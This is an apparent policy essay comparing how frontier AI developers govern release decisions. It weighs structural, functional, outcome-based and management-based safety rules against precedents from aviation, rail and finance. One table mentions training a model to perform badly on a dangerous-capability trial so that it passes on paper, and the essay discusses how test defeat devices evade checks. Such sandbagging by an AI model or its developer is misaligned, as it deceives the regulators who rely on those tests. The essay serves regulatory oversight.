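# Common Minimum Safety Standards for Frontier AI Developers with Different Structures

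## What must a common minimum standard cover, given how developers differ?

A common minimum safety standard for frontier AI is a level of care that every company building the most capable AI models must reach, whatever its legal form, size or business. Several governments have begun to write such standards. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and the code's Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code) deals with the largest risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law in the United States, licensed outside bodies would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The companies under these rules have little in common as organisations. A trust with no financial stake elects most of one company's directors, a rocket manufacturer owns another company, and a third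 lets anyone download its models.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide variety of tasks. Each law sets its own criteria for which developers qualify. A developer's safety framework is its written policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

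Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. The developer picks a dangerous ability and defines a capability threshold, the level at which ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. It then tests new models against that threshold, trying to draw out everything they can do. If a model reaches the threshold, stronger safeguards must be in place before release. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology once it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development.

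Best practice is what the most careful company does, and it changes whenever someone finds a better method, but a minimum standard has to be something the other companies can meet and an authority can enforce. The gap between the two is currently large. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates twelve frameworks, a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, triple the current median. Making that combination of practices the legal minimum would probably put nearly every developer in breach as soon as it took effect.

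A minimum standard can also leave developers free to choose how they are organised. For example, it could require that someone with no stake in a launch be able to stop it. A trust, a board committee or a risk officer at a parent company could all meet that requirement. A rule that every developer must set up a trust would force Google to reorganise and might not improve safety. Regulators can word a requirement as a structure, a task or a result, and their choice affects how much freedom developers have over their structure.

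### The first shared minimum: Seoul, 2024

The first attempt at a common minimum standard let each company write its own safety framework. The British and South Korean governments announced this voluntary pledge at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and the UK government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at the time and four joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories agreed to set risk thresholds and check how close their models came to them, to assign roles and sufficient resources inside the company, and to be appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.

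Under the pledge, each company set its own risk thresholds. The UK government announced that governments had also agreed, for the first time, to develop shared thresholds, with proposals due for discussion at the French summit.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number more than doubled during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published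 a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine developers using evidence up to June 2026. The total has probably changed little since METR's count.

METR also checked the twelve documents for nine elements and found only three in all of them: safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven documents cover protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. These counts don't measure the quality of each element.

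The documents don't cover the same dangers. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Google DeepMind's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A minimum standard limited to what all twelve companies already share would be very weak, because a company could meet it without naming any model ability that would make the company stop.

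A larger weakness is that a company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors' actions. All four were on METR's December list of companies with conditions for halting deployment. A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But that argument supports a minimum standard for all of them at once, and such a standard would do little if each company could lower it by itself. Most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,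 2026), though a few jurisdictions have started to turn some practices into legal requirements.

### Who can stop a release at six developers

Safety and revenue conflict most directly over release, so release decisions show most clearly how differently these companies work. The table's entries on release and audit follow the Future of Life Institute's summary of the frameworks in force in spring 2026. "None described" means that the framework describes no such function, though the company may still have one.

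| Developer | Legal form and control | Who can stop a release | Who appoints them | Audit of safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation; a trust elects four of seven directors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive | Outside review of procedure about once a year; no mention of internal audit |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Company leadership; a board committee can reverse its decision | The committee belongs to the foundation | Outside audits of security controls; no mention of internal audit |
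| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google | A "governance function" without a name | Not public | None described |
| Meta | Listed company under founder control | Chief AI Officer | Company management | None described |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Nobody named | Not public | None described |
| Mistral | For-profit company; releases open weights | Not public | Not public | No published framework |

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its board must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, but public shareholders cannot outvote the holders of two special shares. One gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote through Founder LLC, and the other lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50,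 breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as five people with no financial interest in the company. Sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The Trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

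The extent of the Trust's power is open to dispute. It cannot dismiss the chief executive and must act through the directors it elects (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reads the share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports secondhand that one of the Trust's four directors needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. If that is right, the committee's membership matters. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on it under a Nasdaq exemption for companies with a controlling holder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

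The Trust does not ordinarily decide on launches. Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approves deployments on the basis of risk assessments, and the chief executive makes the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the risk report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk competitors already pose. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors.

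A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, and held equity worth about $130 billion after a restructuring in October 2025. A Safety Advisory Group inside the company studies test results and recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can then reverse the leadership's decision or order a different course. On paper, this is the clearest power over a release held by anyone above the executives at the six developers. The Future of Life Institute still wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the advisory group.

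Google DeepMind deploys a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The current framework does not identify that function, though an earlier version listed several internal councils as examples. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Meta is more definite. Its Chief AI Officer approves each deployment and oversees the entire evaluation and mitigation process before it. The board has general oversight but no stated power over particular releases. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes through a special class of shares.

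xAI has changed hands. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued it at roughly $250 billion. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June, raising $75 billion by the figures in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That offering concentrated power with Musk, according to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI's framework dates from August 2025, before the purchase. It provides for owners of individual risks but for nobody who decides on release, and it leaves room to launch a model when the expected benefits outweigh a risk that a test has identified.

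Mistral, the French developer, releases model weights for anyone to download. It signed the Seoul commitments but has published no safety framework, so outsiders can't tell who at the company could stop a release. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, haven't published one either.

### Which differences change what a rule can demand

A minimum standard that fits all six companies has to cover which dangers, thresholds and tests a framework includes. It also has to cover who can say no in the final decision, what they could lose by doing so, what resources they have, and whether their refusal still has any effect after launch.

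Legal form matters less than it seems to. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and was still describing itself as one in court in May 2025. A rule that gave credit for benefit corporation status would have credited xAI after it had given up that status. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, but executives at both still make the first decision on a launch, as they do at Meta.

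The power to halt a release matters a great deal, and each company falls short on it in a different way. Google DeepMind would mostly have to say who holds the power, which is easy and requires no reorganisation. Meta already names someone, but everyone who might overrule the Chief AI Officer works under a founder whom the other shareholders cannot outvote. Something similar probably holds for xAI inside SpaceX. Another internal committee may add little at either company. A duty to record the decision and report it to someone outside the company would likely do more.

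All of these companies have conflicts of interest, including those with unusual structures. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. It has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but with commitments of that size, every month of delay is expensive. The best feature of the Trust's design is that its members gain nothing from a launch, but they don't decide whether to launch. The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest in the company it oversees, because its stake in that company funds its charitable work. A rule cannot remove these pressures, but it can require that at least one person who reviews a release has pay and prospects that don't depend on it. Any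 of the six companies could arrange that without changing its ownership.

It is harder to judge how much differences in resources should matter. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, while Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre has "10+" technical staff. A serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons probably costs about the same for any developer, so it is a far greater burden for Z.ai. But money doesn't fully explain how much safety research developers publish. The Institute counted publications on safety research relevant to extreme risks and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba and none from xAI, which has one of the richest owners in the industry. A small company's model can also be as dangerous as a large one's. Limited resources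 are therefore a better reason to let small developers share tests or buy them in than to let them skip the tests, though where the legal thresholds should lie is a separate question.

Of the differences between developers, open weights most affect what a standard can require. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a mistake after release. xAI's framework, for example, includes revoking accounts and temporarily shutting down a system. A developer can't do this to copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues noted in their 2025 update that users can modify an open-weight model without the developer's oversight, and researchers have retrained models on fewer than 100 examples to undo techniques meant to make them resist harmful modification. Mistral could not obey a rule that required it to monitor all use of an open-weight model and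 withdraw it after an incident.

Open-weight developers have to put the same protection in place earlier. They would have to test the model on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards. They could also filter dangerous material from the training data, which some recent evidence suggests holds up better against misuse than later fixes. This makes the rule stricter for them before release, and they can fairly object that openness has its own safety benefits, since it gives outside researchers a depth of access that closed companies seldom grant. That is a good argument against banning open weights, but a weaker one against requiring more before publication, because publication is the last decision the developer controls. It therefore matters more who can block a release at Mistral or DeepSeek than at a company that can still withdraw its model, and neither Mistral nor DeepSeek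 has published who can.

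## Should a standard prescribe structures, functions or outcomes?

A legislature that wants someone at every frontier developer to be able to block a dangerous release could word the rule in several ways. It could order each company to set up a particular committee, require an independent review of each release without specifying who does it, or limit how dangerous a released model may be without specifying who decides. Scholars of regulation have studied this choice for decades, mostly in connection with pollution, food and factories. Their work applies fairly well to AI because there too the central difficulty is that the company knows far more about the risk than the authority does.

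### Rules on means, results and management

For a long time the literature concentrated on two kinds of rule. A rule on means specifies what firms must install or do, such as fitting a certain filter to a chimney. A rule on results sets a level, such as the maximum exposure to a chemical allowed for workers, and lets firms choose how to meet it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) drew attention to a third option that most scholars had overlooked. Under management-based regulation, a firm must study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, in most versions, follow the plan. The regulator sets the criteria for a good plan.

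American meat plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. Each plant lists what could contaminate the meat at each step of production. It picks the points where it can control those hazards, sets a limit for each, and records whether it stayed within the limit. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records.

Coglianese and Lazer expect the right choice to depend on how cheaply the authority can measure the result it cares about and how alike the firms are, including whether their technology stays the same over time. If measurement is cheap, rules on results work well because firms can look for the least expensive way to comply. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the authority can find one good method and require it of everyone. Management-based rules are most useful where neither condition holds, as with chemical accidents. These accidents are rare, plants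 differ enormously, and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely.

Frontier AI looks like a similar case. An authority can't measure catastrophes that haven't happened, and tests of a model's abilities are only a stand-in for them. Developers differ a great deal in ownership and control, but their technology is fairly similar at any one moment, so a detailed rule on how to store model weights, for example, could suit all of them for a while. The rule would probably go out of date quickly, though, and Coglianese and Lazer consider that as good a reason as differences between firms to avoid rules on means.

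A structural requirement is a strict rule on means because it specifies a body that a company must have. A functional requirement is a looser rule on means because it specifies a task but lets the company choose who performs it. An outcome requirement is a rule on results.

Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show how a duty to plan can backfire. A firm learns its net gain from carrying out a plan only by planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on the expected gain. With no rule, it plans if the expected gain exceeds the cost of planning, and it carries out the plan if the actual gain turns out to be positive. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the law would force the firm to carry out whatever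 it finds, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a measure that costs the firm $2 million and benefits only the public. The expected gain falls to minus $100,000, so a firm that would have studied its hazards voluntarily now has a reason not to.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that when planning and following through each cost a firm more than they bring in, which they think is probably the most common case, the authority has to enforce both. In their model, a firm carries out a costly plan only if the expected penalty for ignoring it is greater than the cost. For a frontier developer, planning includes testing a new model, and following through on a bad result can mean an expensive delay. If holding back a release would cost $100 million and the company sees a one-in-ten chance of getting caught if it releases anyway, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion.

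### One aim written as four rules

Suppose the aim is that someone independent can stop an unsafe release, and that the law will apply to three invented companies.

A charitable foundation controls the first company and appoints its board. Three outside directors form a safety committee that can overturn any launch decision, but the committee meets once a quarter and sees test results only when it asks for them. The second company is a unit of a listed group and has no board of its own. The group's chief risk officer receives the unit's test results before each launch and can veto the launch. She earns a fixed salary, and only the group's board can dismiss her. The third company is a start-up with 60 employees. Its directors are two founders and an investor, and the chief executive decides on launches.

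The legislature could write its aim in any of these ways:

- Structural: the developer's board must have a safety committee of at least three outside directors, with the power to stop any release.
- Functional: before each release, someone whose pay and job do not depend on the launch must study the test results and be able to stop it.
- Outcome: no developer may release a model that raises novices' success rate by more than five percentage points in a standard trial of tasks related to biological weapons.
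- Management-based: the developer must write a plan for recognising and stopping unsafe releases, follow the plan, and keep a record of each decision.

| Rule | Foundation-controlled company | Unit of a listed group | 60-person start-up | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Passes | Fails, because it has no board | Fails until it adds three outside directors | Send the committee a short summary the night before launch |
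| Functional | Fails until the committee sees results before each launch | Passes | Fails until it gives an outside reviewer a veto | Choose a reviewer who never objects |
| Outcome | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model, but the trial may be hard to afford | Train the model to do badly on the trial's tasks |
| Management-based | Passes once it writes and follows a plan | Passes once it writes down what it already does | Passes, even if the plan leaves every decision to the chief executive | Leave out any hazard that would be expensive to fix |

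Of the two larger companies, the structural rule fails the one with the better check. Someone outside the listed group's unit sees the evidence in time and can act on it, yet the unit fails. The foundation-controlled company passes, even though its committee might not learn of a launch until it is public. To comply, the listed group could turn the unit into a subsidiary with its own board, but the group would appoint the directors and could remove them. The reorganisation would cost money and might leave a weaker check than before.

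The functional rule allows a more accurate assessment of the companies, but somebody has to decide what counts as independent. If the start-up pays its outside reviewer and can hire a different one next year, the reviewer has a reason to give it a favorable review. Coglianese and Lazer raise this problem about private inspectors in general. A law could reduce it by requiring multi-year contracts or by letting the authority choose the reviewer.

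The outcome rule does not require a developer to have an independent person who can veto a model. This matters even when a model passes the trial, because the trial covers one danger, and a person with a veto is most valuable for the dangers that nobody has written a trial for yet.

The management-based rule does the least to guarantee independence, as the start-up's plan shows. But it produces a written record of why each release went ahead, which an outsider can check later. It also combines easily with the functional rule, because the legislature only has to require the plan to give the power to stop a release to someone whose pay and job don't depend on the launch.

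### How such rules have worked elsewhere

The best statistical evidence on management-based rules comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those that had to plan with those that did not. Plants that had to plan cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after count because it includes plants in states without such rules.

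Requiring companies to write plans may not work as well for AI as it has for plants that use chemicals. A plant that uses less of a chemical often saves money, which gives it a reason to follow its plan. Massachusetts doesn't require plants to carry out their plans, yet about 80% of those surveyed said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. A developer rarely saves money by holding back a finished model, so it has less financial reason to follow a plan that calls for doing so.

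Food safety is a closer match, because buyers can rarely trace an illness to one plant and so a careless plant often escapes the consequences. When the US Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Even so, *Salmonella* in the products the department sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, note that other causes may have contributed. Still, it seems a planning rule can do some good even when most plans are deficient.

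New Zealand's experience with its building code shows how a rule on results can fail. From 1 January 1993, the country replaced detailed building standards with a code that set out how a building had to perform. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* says the purpose was to encourage innovation and efficiency in the building industry. Many of the homes built under the code leaked. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion, and describes the affair as a standard example of how not to use performance-based regulation.

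Part of the trouble was that nobody learned of the failures in time. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* puts some of the blame on enforcement by separate local authorities, with too little feedback on what was going wrong. Insurance and lawsuits, which might have made builders more careful, also failed to identify the main causes and put a price on them. The political scientist Peter May found related problems when he compared rules on results and on management systems in building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) argues that gaps in accountability weakened these regimes and left room for subtle forms of capture, in which an authority comes to serve the firms it oversees.

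But New Zealand's 2004 replacement was still performance-based, though more conservative, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. I think the code needed closer checking more than it needed a different philosophy.

Volkswagen deliberately evaded emissions limits by programming its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test, run cleanly during it, and then switch to a setting that gave more power and better fuel economy. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted level of pollution. The scheme went undiscovered for nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. Their engines released over a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths, and the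 makers settled for $83 million.

*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that American law already banned devices built to defeat the test. Stricter wording would therefore not have helped. Coglianese and Nash conclude that a rule on results is only as good as its test, and that regulators have to keep looking for signs of evasion. The same would apply to the biological-weapons trial in the outcome rule above. An authority could keep the tasks secret, change them often and repeat the trial on the version customers use. It would then need its own technical staff, which makes a rule meant to leave the details to companies somewhat less appealing.

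### Which kind of rule suits frontier AI

Most recent work on AI favours flexible rules with close supervision. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed design rules or one set of performance tests. A uniform test can still work for a narrow product, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for one. They recommend management-based regulation, with outside audits so that companies don't treat it as a formality. They also accept specific rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when someone asks for self-harm instructions.

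Part of their argument rests on the variety of AI, from medical scans to self-driving cars. That part is weaker for frontier developers, which are few and make similar products. With so few developers, an authority could also read every plan before a release. Coglianese and Lazer note that an authority can approve plans in advance only if it has enough resources for the number of sites. The American rule on workplace chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, so advance approval there would be very expensive.

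*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes requirements as ranging from broad principles, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as one that prescribes an exact testing protocol. It recommends starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building up the authority's expertise. Requirements would then become more specific as knowledge improves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends a similar approach for Britain, in which companies must meet requirements but have considerable freedom in how they do so.

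Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and say that more detailed rules might be better if some of them are wrong. At least two are open to doubt. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. However, the meat inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan but could not judge the plan itself. They also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Google can pay lawyers to work that out, but a 60-person start-up would probably prefer a clear instruction.

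*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating the firm instead of the model, because a threshold based on a model's characteristics soon goes out of date. For example, much of the ability of reasoning models comes from extra training after the initial stage. A rule about who can stop a release already applies to the firm, so it doesn't need rewriting each time developers change their training methods.

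### Structural or functional

The choice between structural and functional rules depends more on argument, because none of the evidence from pollution, buildings or cars tests a rule about who sits on a committee. A structural rule is attractive because an official can check compliance in an afternoon without knowing anything about AI. That matters when expertise is scarce. Two of the Department of Agriculture's largest inspection offices, for example, said they might need up to five more years just to review the plans of the plants they oversaw. A structural rule is also hard to reinterpret. A company can't claim to have a required committee if none exists, whereas a company in a hurry can persuade itself that a quick look by a friendly colleague was an independent review.

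However, the official can easily check only that the committee exists, and the hypothetical foundation-controlled company had a committee that saw nothing before a launch. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, uniform rules on means also suit firms that are alike, but frontier developers differ most in the structures that such a rule would govern.

A functional rule can fit any of them, and it still applies after a reorganisation. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, a rule about a committee of xAI's board would have become unclear about which company's board it covered, but a rule that someone independent must be able to stop a release would have applied immediately to whoever made the decision.

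The serious objection is that people can argue endlessly over what a word like "independent" means. Schuett and colleagues accept that broad principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. But a legislature can define independence through facts: who sets the reviewer's pay, who can dismiss the reviewer, and when the reviewer received the test results. An official can check these facts almost as easily as a committee's membership. They don't show whether the reviewer understood the results, which is a reason to have an outside expert examine some of the decisions too.

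A functional rule defined in this way, together with a duty to write a plan and follow it, seems the best basis for a common minimum. The EU Code also allocates responsibilities by task, and regulators in aviation, rail and finance have long had to judge unfamiliar arrangements. For companies that want more certainty, the authority could list structures that it will normally accept. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for fish processors similarly describes controls that the agency would probably approve, and a processor may use different ones if it can show scientifically that they are as safe. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms and inspectors may come to treat such guidance as binding. If the list for AI described only a board committee, Google and the 60-person start-up would both feel pressure to set one up, so it should include at least one arrangement that suits each kind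 of company.

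## How do other industries judge that different arrangements are equally safe?

A company whose arrangement isn't on an authority's list of accepted ones needs a way to prove that it works as well as those on the list. Other industries have long dealt with this problem. American aviation officials sometimes approve a design that does not comply with a rule, and European railways can choose among three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable. American financial regulators let some foreign firms follow their home rules, and British listed companies may depart from a governance code if they explain why.

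| Field | Claim to prove | Who must prove it | Who judges | What can end or reopen acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Other features make up for the rule that the design breaks | The manufacturer | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | An FAA order to modify aircraft already in service |
| European rail | A change to the railway carries an acceptable risk | The company making the change | An independent assessor, though the company makes the final decision | A newly discovered hazard |
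| US derivatives | A foreign country's rules achieve comparable results | The firms, their trade associations or their home regulator | The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Failure to meet the conditions of the order |
| UK corporate governance | The company has a good reason to depart from the code | The company | Its shareholders | A new explanation in the next annual report |

### Aviation: a parachute instead of spin recovery

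An aircraft manufacturer in the United States needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a design that breaks a rule can still qualify if other factors provide "an equivalent level of safety". Even if the design meets every rule, the aircraft must have no feature that makes it unsafe.

The manufacturer must request the finding and supply the data. According to the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers and Development of Equivalent Levels* (2014), the office handling the project then writes up the manufacturer's case and its own position. A second office, responsible for standards for that class of aircraft, compares the case with similar ones and must approve the finding before the FAA issues the certificate. The FAA publishes a memorandum that identifies the rule, describes the compensating features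 and explains why they are enough.

One such finding concerned the Cirrus SR20, a four-seat aircraft that the FAA certified in 1998. Light single-engine aircraft had to either resist spinning or recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn. Cirrus wanted the FAA to count a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground toward this requirement. In a memorandum reproduced in EASA's *Equivalent of safety for Spin requirement* (2004), the FAA distinguished the letter of the rule from its intent, which it took to be giving pilots who lose control by accident a chance to survive.

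FAA staff then looked at how often the existing rule achieved this. Of the 1,771 stall and spin accidents they reviewed, only 130 began above the height at which aircraft circle an airport before landing. Below that height, a pilot has too little room to recover. After excluding aircraft approved for deliberate spins and accidents involving weather, they were left with nine in which the pilot had a realistic chance of recovering. They also compared the parachute with spin recovery in eleven situations, such as a stall while turning to land. They judged the parachute better in six and no worse in the other five.

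The finding also depended on a physical measurement. Cirrus proposed that the parachute should pass if the aircraft lost no more height before the parachute fully opened than similar aircraft typically lose in a spin and recovery. The height lost before opening included a three-second delay for the pilot to react. The FAA adopted a similar condition but added others, because it worried that a manufacturer relying on a parachute would neglect how the aircraft behaved before a spin. For instance, with the control stick held fully back, a pilot of ordinary skill had to be able to roll the SR20 from a 15-degree bank on one side to a 15-degree bank on the other.

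The European authorities wanted more proof than the FAA, so Cirrus carried out over 60 test spins for them. The aircraft recovered within one turn every time but lost 1,200 to 1,800 feet, while the flight manual gives 920 feet as the minimum loss with the parachute. The Europeans still drafted their own condition, with an additional stall test and a spin demonstration. A Cirrus data sheet from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, lists a European special condition on spins alongside the FAA's finding. Part of the disagreement was legal, since the European rule had no spin-resistance option, but it also shows that two competent authorities can study the same aircraft and ask for different proof.

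Soon after the approval, the supplier was testing the same parachute unit for another aircraft and found a fault that could stop it from firing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Cirrus Design Corporation Models SR20 and SR22 Airplanes* (2002) gave owners 90 days to fit redesigned parts, at about $706 for each of 391 American aircraft. The New Zealand CAA's *Type Acceptance Report* (2017) records one failed attempt to use the parachute before the first success in October 2002.

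The fault was especially serious because the parachute had replaced a required protection. When Cirrus later put a parachute on a small jet as an optional extra, the FAA proposed to let the company skip in-flight tests, as Flying reported in *FAA Says Cirrus Won’t Have to Test Jet Parachute in Flight*. By the same logic, an AI developer that adds a second monitoring system shouldn't need much proof that the new system works unless the developer wants to drop the required one.

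### Rail: three ways to accept a risk

European railways use a procedure called the Common Safety Method whenever a company makes a significant change to equipment, operations or organisation. The European Commission (2013) allows the company to justify each risk in any of three ways:

- It can follow a code of practice that the railway industry widely recognises and that covers the hazard.
- It can compare the change with a reference system, meaning a similar system that use has already shown to be acceptably safe. The two must have similar functions and connections to other equipment, and must work under similar operating and environmental conditions. The older system must also still qualify for approval today.
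- It can estimate the risk directly, in numbers or in words, and compare the result with criteria based on law.

Suppose a company wants to install new door controls on a train. It could follow an established code, or show that the new controls resemble ones already working on similar trains. If the new controls differ from those, such as in how they detect a trapped passenger, the company has to show that the difference leaves passengers at least as safe. If neither method covers the difference, it has to estimate how often the controls would fail and how badly people would be hurt.

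The company chooses the route, and the independent assessor may not impose a different one. The assessor checks whether the company has applied the method properly, and can work for the company if it is competent and independent enough. The company may reject the assessor's conclusions, but it must record its reasons and sign a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards. The national authority can demand further analysis only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This procedure relies much more on the company's judgment than the FAA's does, since under the FAA's a company cannot proceed until officials agree.

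The method also addresses the risk that a company splits a large change into small ones and declares each insignificant. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires companies to judge a change together with all the safety-related changes since the last full assessment. Frontier AI has the same problem, because developers update models often and a rule that covered only the latest update could miss a large change made over several months.

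### Finance: comparing one rulebook with another

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Firms that deal in swaps must hold capital, roughly their own money, to absorb losses. A French dealer with American customers could face both European and American capital rules. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) lets the dealer satisfy the American rules by obeying the European ones if the agency has found them comparable, a system called substituted compliance.

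Three trade associations applied for such a finding for France and Germany. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Requests Comment on Comparability Determination for German and French Capital Requirements* lists what the CFTC considers: the scope and aims of the foreign rules, their outcomes, whether the authorities can supervise firms and enforce the rules, and any cooperation agreement. The CFTC granted the request in June 2024, with conditions.

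The two sets of rules don't need to use the same method. In May 2026 the CFTC accepted European rules for investment firms in place of its own approach based on bank capital, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Substituted Compliance for French Nonbank Swap Dealers*. The agency's attention to enforcement is sensible, since a strict rule may protect customers less than a looser one if only the looser one is enforced.

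It is hard to decide how similar the results must be. FX Markets' *CFTC cross-border rules slammed as ‘rushed’* reported that when the CFTC first adopted an outcomes-based approach to foreign rules, lawyers called its cross-border rules confusing and rushed, and one commissioner questioned how the agency would make its decisions. When the agency proposed its first finding on capital, for Japan, Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero asked whether it should add conditions on which assets count as capital, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes First Substituted Compliance Determination for Capital Requirements*. Two rules can require the same amount of capital but give different protection if one counts assets that are hard to sell in a crisis.

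### Corporate governance: comply or explain

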